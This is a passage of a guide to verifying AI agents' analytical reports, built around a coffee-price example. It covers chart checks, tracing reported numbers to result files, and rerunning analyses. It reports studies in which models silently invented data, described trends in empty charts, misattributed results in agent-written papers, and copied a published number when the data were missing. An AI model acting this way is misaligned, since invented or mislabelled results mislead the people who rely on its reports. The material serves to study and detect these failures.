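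One of its examples is global temperature, where a small change can matter a lot but would be almost invisible on an axis that starts at zero. The lie factor is a poor guide here because the zero point of a temperature scale like Celsius or Fahrenheit is arbitrary. A rise from 14°C to 15°C is a 7% increase in Celsius but only 3% in Fahrenheit.

A line chart with a truncated axis can make ordinary variation look dramatic. The coffee chart should therefore show the confidence interval and mark the 2-bag change the manager considers important, so readers can judge the size of the fall.

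Three other choices can distort a chart or hide part of the data:

- With two vertical axes, the designer can make two lines cross almost anywhere by changing one scale. A chart of coffee prices and sales could instead set both to 100 before March. Prices then rise to 112.5 and sales fall to 92 on the same axis.
- Unequal bins make wide groups look large. If 100 customers are aged 20 to 29 and 240 are aged 30 to 59, the second bar is taller, although it represents only 8 customers per year of age compared with 10. The chart should use equal bins or show customers per year of age.
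- A selective date range can create a trend. If the coffee chart began during a promotion in late February, the later fall would look much larger than it does from January. The chart should cover the whole period in the analysis plan.

### How often models draw misleading charts

The most detailed counts of chart flaws come from research on people using chatbots. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualization to make charts of film and car data with ChatGPT. Three researchers examined the 178 charts and found an average of 1.89 design flaws in each. The most common were missing units (70), labels that didn't suit the data, such as money in scientific notation (68), and truncated axes (50). Many of these flaws would annoy readers rather than mislead them, so the average doesn't show how many charts were misleading.

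The researchers judged 42 of the charts unusable or hard to use. ChatGPT didn't identify any of them as a problem, although it suggested optional improvements for 30. Participants tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions.

Two participants received nearly identical line charts of film budgets and revenue that showed opposite trends, because one plotted yearly averages and the other yearly totals. A chart labelled only "coffee sales" could similarly show either the average or the total. In the shops where the price rose, average sales fell by 8%, from 50 to 46 bags. The recorded total fell by 31%, from 1,000 bags a day to 690, because five shops stopped sending records.

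The researchers also gave the participants' opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini averaged 0.72 design flaws per chart and Claude 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT on the same requests. But Claude often left out data points without saying so, and in one case it described a strong downward slope in an empty chart.

Models invent data less often when they receive a readable file. *Raiven* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on 100 chart requests each. Claude Opus 4.6 invented or replaced data in 4% of its charts, and ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2%. The graders had also built a competing system, so they had an interest in the result.

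Files that are hard for AI tools to read seem riskier. In a separate part of the study, seven visualization experts used AI tools to chart a three-dimensional dataset. Several tools couldn't read the file and silently made up data instead. One expert worked for over 20 minutes before noticing that the data was fake.

Models can also plot wrong numbers when they have to find the data in long documents. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) set 1,482 charting tasks based on scientific papers, company filings and market reports. On the market reports, which averaged 218 pages, Gemini 3 Pro's charts passed 74% of the visual checks, but the model scored only 0.20 out of 1 for extracting the source values and 0.45 for the values it calculated from them. Both scores are approximate because the software compared numbers without checking their labels.

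An agent that can inspect its own charts may handle data more accurately. Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, asked models 25 questions about official Dutch statistics. Eight models that wrote their code in one attempt scored between 4.9 and 7.4 out of 10 for handling the data correctly. Common faults included hard-coded values, missing aggregation and axes that exaggerated small changes. Claude 3.7 scored 9.4 when it could run its code, look at the chart and revise it. The researchers didn't test Claude 3.7 without these steps, so part of the improvement may come from the model itself.

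Little evidence exists about charts in the finished reports of autonomous agents, and none of these studies measures how often such charts are misleading. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-World*, tested agents on 260 realistic charting tasks, and the best scores ranged from 40% to 51% depending on the type of task. These scores combine accuracy with appearance and other qualities, so they don't show how many charts were misleading. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives examples of agent-written papers containing claims that their own figures didn't clearly show, but not a rate.

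Agents' built-in checks may not help much. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, these checks usually assess whether a chart is readable and plausible. They rarely recalculate the plotted values from the data or look for a misleading axis.

### Whether software can spot a misleading chart

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misviz, a benchmark of 2,604 real charts. About 70% have at least one of 12 design faults, such as a truncated axis, a 3D effect or bars that don't match their printed values. OpenAI's o3 caught 90% of the misleading charts, and GPT-4.1 caught 94%. The published results imply that o3 also wrongly flagged about 31% of the sound charts, and GPT-4.1 about 39%.

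False alarms matter more when most charts are sound. Suppose a company checks 100 charts, of which 10 are misleading. A model with o3's rates would flag 9 of those 10 and about 28 of the 90 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Newer models may do better.

Software that reads a chart's axis settings directly can avoid most false alarms. Tonglet and colleagues wrote a rule-based checker and gave it the true axis data for a set of computer-generated charts. Of the charts it flagged, 99.7% were misleading, but it caught only 52% of the misleading charts, partly because its rules cover six of the 12 faults.

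When the same checker had to extract the axes from images of real charts, it caught only 20% of the misleading ones. Only 63% of its warnings were correct, which is worse than flagging charts at random, since 70% of the charts were misleading. The reviewer should therefore run such a checker on the plotting code or axis data. *VizLinter* (2021) describes an early tool of this kind, which reads charts written in the Vega-Lite format and suggests corrections.

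These tools are poorly suited to finding omissions. Misviz excludes charts that follow the design rules but mislead through incomplete data or the claim attached to them. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 posts about COVID-19 and included errors such as cherry-picked dates. When the models weren't told which charts were misleading, they gave similar explanations of what might be wrong for misleading and sound charts. A model's fluent criticism of a chart is therefore weak evidence that the chart has a fault.

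Misleading charts can also deceive AI models. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gave agents 140 pairs of tasks, one with a clean chart and one with a misleading chart. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 117 of the tasks with clean charts but failed 48 of those (41%) when the chart was misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 48 of the 119 it had completed with clean charts (40%).

An AI reviewer may also discuss a figure without comparing it with the text. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, had six models review 31 scientific papers, each with a known contradiction between a figure or table and the text. The reviews mentioned the relevant figure or table 61% of the time but identified the contradiction only 3% of the time. In a separate experiment, naming the figure raised the detection rate from 4% to 20%, while a general instruction to check for contradictions didn't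 help. These rates may be too high, because two human readers confirmed only 10 of the 19 detections they checked. An AI reviewer should therefore receive one named figure at a time, and a person should still compare the figure with the text.

### How to check a chart by redrawing it

The reviewer needs the plotting code and a table of the plotted values for every figure, as well as the result file that the analysis code wrote. The check has four steps:

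1. Compare the plotted values with the result file.
2. Redraw the chart from the result file with ordinary axes.
3. Check the axes, units, dates, groups and sample sizes.
4. Compare the redrawn chart with each sentence in the report that refers to it.

For a bar chart made with the Python library Matplotlib, a few lines of code can do the first comparison. Here `ax` is the agent's chart, and `results` is the result file with its rows in the same order as the bars:

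```python
plotted = [bar.get_height() for bar in ax.patches]
saved = results["bags_per_day"].tolist()

assert len(plotted) == len(saved)
print(max(abs(p - s) for p, s in zip(plotted, saved)))
print(ax.get_ylim())
```

The code stops with an error if the number of bars differs from the number of rows in the file, which would reveal a dropped group. It then prints the largest difference between a bar and its saved value, which should be zero apart from rounding. The last line prints the limits of the vertical axis. For the distorted coffee chart, the difference would be zero but the lower limit would be 44. In a spreadsheet, the reviewer can change one cell and see whether the chart changes. If it doesn't, the agent probably typed the values directly into the chart.

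Matplotlib normally starts bars at zero, so a cut axis on a bar chart usually means the agent's code set the limits. The reviewer can search the code for `ylim` to find the line that did this. Matplotlib fits a line chart's axis to the data by default, so the reviewer should draw one version with the default axis and another that starts at zero. If the trend looks important in only one version, the report should state the size of the change in words.

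The reviewer should redraw the chart with separate code instead of asking the agent for a better version. When participants in the *Vibe Visualizing* study asked ChatGPT to remove clutter from a chart, 11 of 16 attempts failed. Ordinary code needs checking too. The software in *Raiven* never invented data, but it sorted time labels alphabetically, so t10 came before t2.

The redrawn coffee chart could show three dots: a change of −4 bags where the price rose, −1 in the other shops, and an estimated effect of −3 with its confidence interval. The axis label should read "change in bags per shop per day", and the caption should say that the chart includes 15 of the 20 shops where the price rose and all 20 others. The report's claim that sales "collapsed" would then look unjustified. Redrawing can't reveal an error in the result file, and a carefully drawn chart of pure noise can still look persuasive.

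Keeping a short record for each chart helps. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes a system that links each finding to its computed result, the plotted data and the visible chart feature that supports it. The system then keeps the finding, qualifies it or marks it for reconsideration. A manager could ask for the same record as a table with one row per chart.

Sometimes the reviewer has only the finished figure. If it is a vector image, as many charts in PDF files are, the file stores the exact position of each point. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) presents software that recovers the values and confirms them by redrawing the figure. The reviewer can then see which numbers the agent plotted, but not where they came from.

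An ordinary image gives less precise values. In *PlotPick* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 96% for reading numbers from 300 charts of common types, but any number within 5% of the true value counted as correct. At 50 bags, that allows an error of 2.5 bags, nearly as large as the estimated effect of the price increase. Reading values from an image can therefore expose a badly wrong chart, but the reviewer needs the underlying table to check a small difference.

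## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A misattributed number is real but has the wrong label, like the coffee chain's 5.5% rise in revenue reported as a rise in bags sold. To catch this, the reviewer has to trace each important number to the experiment, metric and run behind it. Some wrong numbers contradict others in the same report, so the reviewer can look for contradictions before opening any files.

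### Checks that need only the report

A free program called statcheck tests whether reported p-values agree with the statistics printed beside them. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four steps:

1. The program converts the article to plain text.
2. It finds results written in the standard style of psychology journals, such as "t(30) = −1.67, p = .03". Here −1.67 is the test statistic (the estimate of −3 divided by its standard error of 1.8), and 30 is the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data the test used.
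3. It recalculates the p-value from those two numbers.
4. It compares the recalculated p-value with the reported one.

In this example, the recalculated p-value is 0.105. The program would flag the reported 0.03 as a gross inconsistency, because the error turns a non-significant result into a significant one.

The program allows for rounding. If an article reports t(28) = 2.0 and p < .05, the recalculated p-value is 0.055. The program still accepts the result, because the unrounded statistic could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from 0.0613 down to 0.0498.

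Nuijten and colleagues ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 results from eight psychology journals. Half of the articles with readable results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. Nuijten (2018) puts the program's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9% for results it can read. In a comparison with a manual check, it read only 67.5% of the results and missed most of those in tables. It can also wrongly flag p-values corrected for multiple tests.

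Few business reports use the psychology style, but the reviewer can do the same calculation in Python's SciPy library with `2 * stats.t.sf(1.67, df=30)`.

The GRIM test checks whether an average of whole numbers is possible. Suppose a report says 15 customers rated the new coffee price on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.45. The ratings should add up to about 3.45 × 15 = 51.75, but their total has to be a whole number. A total of 51 gives an average of 3.40, and 52 gives 3.47. No set of 15 ratings averages 3.45, so either the average or the number of customers is wrong.

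The GRIM test becomes weaker as samples grow. With 15 answers, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a random error has an 85% chance of producing an impossible average. With 75 answers the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more every pair is possible. The average of 46 bags covers 15 shops over 61 days, or 915 daily counts, so the test can't catch an error in it at two decimal places.

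A reader can test percentages in larger samples, up to about 1,000 people if the report gives one decimal place. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology articles, and 36 of them contained at least one apparently impossible average. They obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed an error in every one.

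Neither test can detect a false number that is consistent with the rest of the report. If an agent invents an estimate and a standard error, then has code calculate the p-value, statcheck will find nothing wrong. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent compare the numbers in 144 AI-written papers with the papers' code and logs, and it flagged 206 results that did not match what the experiments had produced. The main problem was a conflict with the stored logs or files in 85.9% of these cases and a mathematically impossible value in 2.9%. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. The report-only checks take minutes and are worth running, but they will miss most wrong results of this kind.

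### Real numbers in the wrong place

To see what unsupported numbers look like in practice, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand 256 numbers from 18 papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*. The annotator saw the sentence or table cell containing each number, along with the three closest-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
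|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The share fell to 81% after the researchers corrected for the sample having too many numbers that their software had already verified. The other six numbers were classed as "not found", but they weren't necessarily invented, and some came from earlier publications.

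The misattributed numbers followed a few patterns. These are examples from the papers, with hypothetical equivalents for the coffee report:

| Mistake | In an agent's paper | In the coffee report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation of 0.045 reported as a method's error | The standard error of 1.8 reported as the effect |
| Wrong group or method | The existing method's score of 0.9992 reported for the new method | The change of −1 in the other shops reported for shops where the price rose |
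| Wrong level of averaging | One run's result reported as the average of three | One shop's change reported as the average change |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 taken from a different version of the experiment | The estimate of −3.9 for large shops reported for all shops |
| Unrelated output | A time of 1.57 seconds reported as a multiplier of 1.57 | The program's running time reported as an effect |
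| Setting instead of result | A configuration value of 0.1000 reported as a score | The threshold of 0.05 reported as the p-value |

A reviewer can use the same list to check a report by hand. For each number that affects the decision, the reviewer finds its entry in the result file and confirms that the metric, group, statistic and run match the sentence.

Misattribution also occurs outside this benchmark. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reran the code behind papers from several automated research systems. In 7 of 12 papers by the AI Scientist v2, the reported score did not match the rerun. In four of those, the system had taken the score from a different experiment in the same project. One of these four papers reported 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79, and the researchers traced the higher figure to a test of a modified version. Another reported a score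 4.7% too low, so these mistakes don't always make the result look better.

### Why searching for the value doesn't work

The obvious automated check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, this search accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that had the wrong source or no source. Misattributed numbers pass because they do appear in the files.

Invented numbers often pass too, because a long run can produce thousands of values. If 5,000 unrelated values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a made-up number with three decimal places has a 99% chance of matching at least one of them (1 − 0.999^5,000). When the researchers changed the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched a value from the run.

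Some systems nevertheless rely on a similar check. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent whose software compares every number in a results table with a list of measured values. The software replaces a number with dashes if no measured value is within 1% of it. This would remove many invented numbers from a short list of results, but a real score in the wrong row would stay.

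### A checker that uses the surrounding words

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the words around a number match the labels in the result file. It uses ordinary code with no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It works as follows:

1. **Extract the numbers.** The software takes every number in the paper with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also saves the nearby words, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
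2. **Index the result files.** It lists every value in the files that the code wrote, together with its label, column heading or log line and the name of the file. It leaves out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows.
3. **Match the values.** A value in a file matches if it rounds to the reported number.
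4. **Score the words.** Each match gets a score for how many words its label shares with the text around the reported number.
5. **Test decoys.** The software repeats the process with slightly different numbers in the same sentence, to see whether they would score as well.
6. **Decide.** It certifies the number if the score is high enough and beats the decoys.

For step 3, let v be the reported number, d its number of decimal places and u a value in a file. They match if:

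|u − v| ≤ 0.5 × 10^(−d)

If v is a percentage, the software also tries 100 × u, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804.

The score in step 4 is:

score = shared words / (√all words × √claim words)

"Claim words" is the number of different meaningful words around the reported number, and "all words" is the number of different words in either place. Suppose the coffee report contains the sentence "The estimated effect of the price increase was −3.0 bags per shop per day". Leaving out small words such as "the" and "per", it has seven words: estimated, effect, price, increase, bags, shop and day. The file `coffee_results.json` contains −3.0 under the label `price_increase.bags_per_shop_day`. The file name and label together also have seven words: coffee, results, price, increase, bags, shop and day. The two lists share five words and contain nine different words, so the score is 5 / (√9 × √7) = 0.63, which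 is above the 0.12 minimum for certification.

In step 5, the decoys differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in both directions. For −3.0 they are −2.8, −3.2, −2.6, −3.4 and so on. The software then calculates:

p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, p is 1/11 (about 0.09) if the reported number beats all of them, and 2/11 (about 0.18) if one decoy matches or beats it. Certification requires p to be at most 0.1, so the reported number has to beat every decoy.

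Two numbers from the labelled papers show the difference this makes. One paper reported that a measure of entropy in a chain of particles rose to 0.8749 bits. A result file contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a score of 0.1000 for one of its methods. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a training setting, with a match score of 0.11, just below the minimum, so the checker did not certify the reported number. The human annotator agreed with both decisions.

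### What certification means

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed these rules before labelling anything, and the result held up on papers they hadn't used during development, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The word score and the decoys protect against different errors. With the word score alone, the checker was also right 92% of the time and found more of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 18.9% of deliberately wrong values, compared with 1.3% when it also used decoys. The decoys therefore matter most when an agent has invented a number that happens to resemble a real result.

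The main weakness is coverage, because the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers in the new papers after adjustment for the way the researchers chose the sample. Most of the others were fine. In a paper with 100 numbers, these results imply roughly the following:

| Checker's decision | Traceable | Not traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Certified (23) | 22 | 1 |
| Not certified (77) | 44 | 33 |

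Most uncertified numbers are correct, but a person still needs to check them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 18, it ranked another entry with the same value above the correct one, often a log line or a vaguely labeled entry. For 13, it found the correct entry but the score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers. The other six came from dense tables of similar results, where incorrect entries matched just as well. An agent can avoid many of these problems by giving results descriptive labels and reporting fewer numbers per sentence.

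The checker can also certify a misattributed number if the labels are similar. Suppose the report states "The price increase raised the number of coffee bags sold by 5.5%", and the file contains 5.5 under `price_increase.revenue_percent`. The two share the words coffee, price and increase, which gives a score of 0.36. If the file is short and contains no decoy values, the checker will certify the statement. It checks only entries with the reported value, so it skips the file's separate entry for bags. The reviewer should still check the main result by hand.

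### Using an AI model as the verifier

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to choose a label. They compared it with the checker on 129 numbers that they hadn't used to tune any method, of which 94 were traceable:

| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Share of traceable numbers found |
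|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| AI verifier | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and AI verifier both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The checker finds a larger share of the traceable numbers in this sample than it would in a whole paper, because the sample includes extra numbers that the checker had certified.

The AI verifier settled far more numbers than the checker, but it was worse at catching misattribution. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the study, the verifier accepted 19, all of them real values from the wrong source, and the checker accepted 7. The verifier also depended on the checker's software to find the candidate entries.

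The two work well together. A reviewer can give low priority to checking numbers that both accept. If only the AI verifier accepts a number, the number is correct about 80% of the time. That rate is useful for deciding what to check next but too low for a number that determines a decision.

### How far these findings extend

The evidence for the four-in-five figure is fairly thin. It comes from 53 unsupported numbers in one benchmark, where every agent started with working code and data. Two of the researchers did all the labelling. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but only after one had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original answers, 75% stayed the same and the rest all changed to "wrong source". The study may therefore have missed some misattribution.

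Other collections of papers contain many more made-up values. In Chen and colleagues' collection of 144 papers, roughly 520 of the flagged claims involved simulated or typed-in values that replaced part of the experiment, compared with 206 results that didn't match the experiments' output. Many of the papers came from older systems, and a language model classified the causes, but a reviewer still shouldn't assume that an unsupported number is an innocent mix-up.

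The share of numbers that the checker certified also varied greatly between agents. Across 99 papers, it averaged 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although the benchmark's AI reviewer had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two results may differ because the AI reviewer checks only a few headline numbers per paper, which Claude Opus 5.5 may get right more often than its other numbers.

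Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents. But they chose about 40% of the labelled numbers because the checker had certified them, which would tend to make those rates look alike. Some of the gap could also come from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files. A low certified share is therefore a reason to check more numbers, but only weak evidence that an agent is less honest.

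The checker needs result files that software can read and papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting format common in science. A company that receives reports as slides or PDFs would have to adapt the checker.

### Reports in which code inserts the numbers

It is easier to prevent misattribution than to find it afterwards. When an agent retypes a number, it can pick up the wrong line or change the value. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) notes that language models sometimes give a wrong figure even when they have received the correct one. The manager can avoid this by requiring the agent to write a template with named gaps, which ordinary code then fills from the result file:

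```python
results = json.load(open("coffee_results.json"))

template = (
    "The estimated effect was {bags_effect:.1f} bags per shop per day "
    "(95% confidence interval {bags_low:.1f} to {bags_high:.1f})."
)

report = template.format(**results)
```

If the result file has no entry called `bags_effect`, the program stops with an error. If the agent uses the wrong entry, the mistake is easy to see, because `{revenue_percent}` would appear in a sentence about bags. The reviewer can also search the template for digits. Apart from dates and fixed labels such as "95%", any digits belong to numbers that the agent typed.

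Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this approach to remove most of the misattribution they found, although they didn't test it. It has some gaps:

- The agent can still misdescribe a result in words, such as "sales almost halved".
- The result file may contain invented values, as in *PRBench*.
- The file may come from the wrong run, so it should record which run produced it.
- Code has to calculate derived figures too. If the report says that sales fell by 6%, the code should divide 3 by 50 and save the answer.

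An agent can also attach a source to each number as it writes. In Meng and colleagues' system, the agent tags each sentence that contains a number with a line in the experiment's log, and software compares the two. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 matched, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. But the software accepts differences of up to 5%, which at 50 bags would be 2.5 bags, nearly the whole effect of the price increase. A match also shows only that the tagged line contains a similar value, so a sentence about bags could match the revenue line. One of the 15 papers had an invented description of its method, although the system had checked its numbers.

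*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) extends the idea to methods and conclusions, linking each to its sources, code and experiments. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of its system's claims were still mismatched or impossible to verify, depending on the task and the type of link. The system did better than three others, mostly because fewer of its claims lacked the records needed to check them. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a common format for such records, in which software can add events but never overwrite them. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the automatic check it proposes, which would compare a paper's numbers with the logs, has not been built.

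*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses code to insert logged values into a report, then checks the finished report. If a line cites a particular log, the numbers in that line must appear in that log. The software also catches a negative result reported as positive, and an average paired with a standard deviation from a different line. In 18 new runs, it raised two false alarms on 289 numbers. One was for a midpoint that the agent's code had calculated from two logged values but not printed. The other was for a number from an input file that the software hadn't searched.

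None of those 18 runs contained the misconduct that the test scenarios were designed to provoke, so the test doesn't show how many false numbers the software would catch. It also covered only numbers with at least three decimal places, which would exclude most figures in a business report.

A number can match its source exactly and still be wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, a script measured how well a model fitted each section of the data, but divided by the number of rows in the whole dataset instead of in that section. The script ran without an error, and the agent copied the wrong values into the report exactly as saved, so the number tracer found nothing wrong. An AI reviewer that read the code found the mistake in all three attempts, while another model missed it every time.

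## Repeating the analysis and testing it on noise

A reviewer can rerun the agent's code, have another agent or person redo the analysis from the original question, or test the finding on new data. These three checks expose different failures, though people often call all of them "replication". The reviewer can also run the agent on data with no real effect to see how often it reports one anyway.

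| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Results that the code never produced | Bad choices in the code, which it repeats exactly |
| Redo the analysis from the question | Coding mistakes and conclusions that depend on one analyst's choices | Errors in the data and mistakes that both analysts make |
| Test on new data | Patterns that arose by chance or through a search | Other causes that affect the old and new data alike |
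| Run the agent on noise | A tendency to report effects that don't exist | Whether this particular finding is true |

### Rerunning the code

The reviewer copies the agent's code and the original sales file to an empty folder, runs the code and compares the output with the report. If the report gives an effect of −3 bags and the code produces −1.2, or no table, the reported number came from somewhere else. The agent may have invented it, edited the result file by hand or used an earlier version of the code.

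A rerun that matches the original result proves less than one that differs. If the code treats the five shops' missing records as zeros, it will give the same wrong answer every time. A rerun will also reproduce any invented values the agent typed into the code. The decay formulas behind the spin-chain figures in *PRBench* would have produced the same false curves every time.

Agents can do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested agents on 221 tasks based on 54 published papers. The agents received each paper's data and code, but not the paper, and had to run the code and answer questions about the results. The researchers first ran all the code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They dropped one score, for example, because it came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. They also included ten tasks with missing data,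 where the correct answer was "No Data".

Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex) 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Codex gave no answer in 17.8% of tasks, often because it couldn't install missing software or fix file paths from someone else's computer. An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence that the result is wrong. Both models are now several releases old.

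The ten tasks with missing data show how a checking agent can go wrong. This table gives the share of correct answers on them:

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, plus a request to match the paper | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The request to match the paper was to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. This request seems to account for most of Codex's drop, while access to the paper explains all of Claude Code's. The agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the data were missing. With only ten tasks and three runs of each, the difference between 63.3% and 70.0% means little.

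This problem was not visible in the overall scores. Codex's success rate on all 221 tasks rose to 74.1% with the confirming request, mainly because it gave up less often. The reviewer should therefore give a checking agent the data and code but not the report, then use ordinary code to compare the agent's numbers with the report's.

### Redoing the analysis from the question

A second analyst, human or AI, can redo the analysis from the manager's request and the raw sales file without seeing the first report or its code. If this analyst also finds a fall of about 3 bags, the estimate is less likely to come from a coding mistake or an unusual choice.

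The two analyses will rarely match digit for digit. Alizadeh and colleagues asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to recover 72 estimates from a published study of immigration and social policy. Both agents matched every estimate exactly when they had the original code. When they had only a description of the methods, they matched about 1% or fewer, but Claude Code still got the direction and statistical significance right 69% of the time, and Codex 78%.

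Many of the mismatches came from details the paper left out. In one survey file, for instance, the value 999,996 meant a person hadn't stated their income, and the paper didn't explain how it had handled these people. Such choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. The reviewer should compare the direction, rough size and confidence interval of the two estimates, and expect the digits to differ.

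A larger mismatch needs an explanation before anyone rejects either analysis. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write its own code to reproduce 20 cancer studies. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, with numbers allowed to differ by up to 5%. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, about 60% involved data problems, such as records that were no longer available, and only 11% involved the agent's own errors.

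Liu and colleagues also had an agent vary the analytic choices behind 579 findings it had fully reproduced. The agent flagged 55 of them (9.5%) because a defensible alternative seemed to seriously undermine a main conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of these flags and found that nine didn't establish that a conclusion was seriously undermined, while one needed further review. An automated second analysis can therefore raise false alarms.

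Agreement between analysts is most useful when they work separately. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that agents given the same data reached different answers, and that AI peer review did not remove the differences. When the agents' analyses did become more alike, it was probably because the agents had imitated examples rather than because reviewers had identified the better method.

### Right-looking results that break when conditions change

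Even agents that work separately can make the same mistake. In *Position*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) describes 28 attempts to tell muons from electrons in a simulated detector. Both particles produce flashes of light in ice, and the agents had to find a difference in when the light arrives.

In seven of the 28 attempts, the agent's result looked right, but its explanation conflicted with its own data. Four of these came from 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, and three from eight attempts with two Gemini models.

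Three of the Claude agents independently measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each flash. At 10 metres from the detector, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that electrons concentrate more of their light at the start. But at 25 metres, the share was 51% for both.

The explanation was also wrong at 10 metres. When Eulig measured the share of light in the first nanosecond instead of the first quarter of the flash, muons had the larger share, at 37% compared with 17% for electrons. The agents' measure depended on the amount of light. Electrons produced about eight times as many detected photons, and a few late ones lengthened the flash, so most of the light fell in its first quarter.

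A rerun at 10 metres or new data from the same distance would have confirmed the agents' result. Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what happens under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it. Suppose the coffee report says that sales fell because customers switched to branded coffee on the same shelf. Sales of branded coffee should then have risen in the shops where the price went up, compared with the other shops. If they didn't, the estimate of −3 bags may still be right, but the manager shouldn't rely on the explanation to predict the effect of a $10 price.

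This check flagged four of the seven cases, and recalculating the first-nanosecond measure flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so these results aren't a detection rate. The study shows that the failure exists, but not how common it is, because it covers one simulation and older models, and Eulig alone classified the attempts.

### Testing on new data

Reanalyzing the same file can't fully replace collecting new data. Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that keeps trying new models on one dataset usually increases the number of plausible explanations, while a well-designed experiment can rule some out.

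If the fall in the coffee analysis turned up only because the agent searched for one, it probably wouldn't reappear in May's sales. But a competitor that opened near several of the affected shops in March could keep their sales low in May. A better test would be to randomly choose ten of the shops that still charge $8 and raise their price too. Because the choice is random, another local change would be unlikely to affect mainly the shops with the new price.

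### Agents that find patterns in noise

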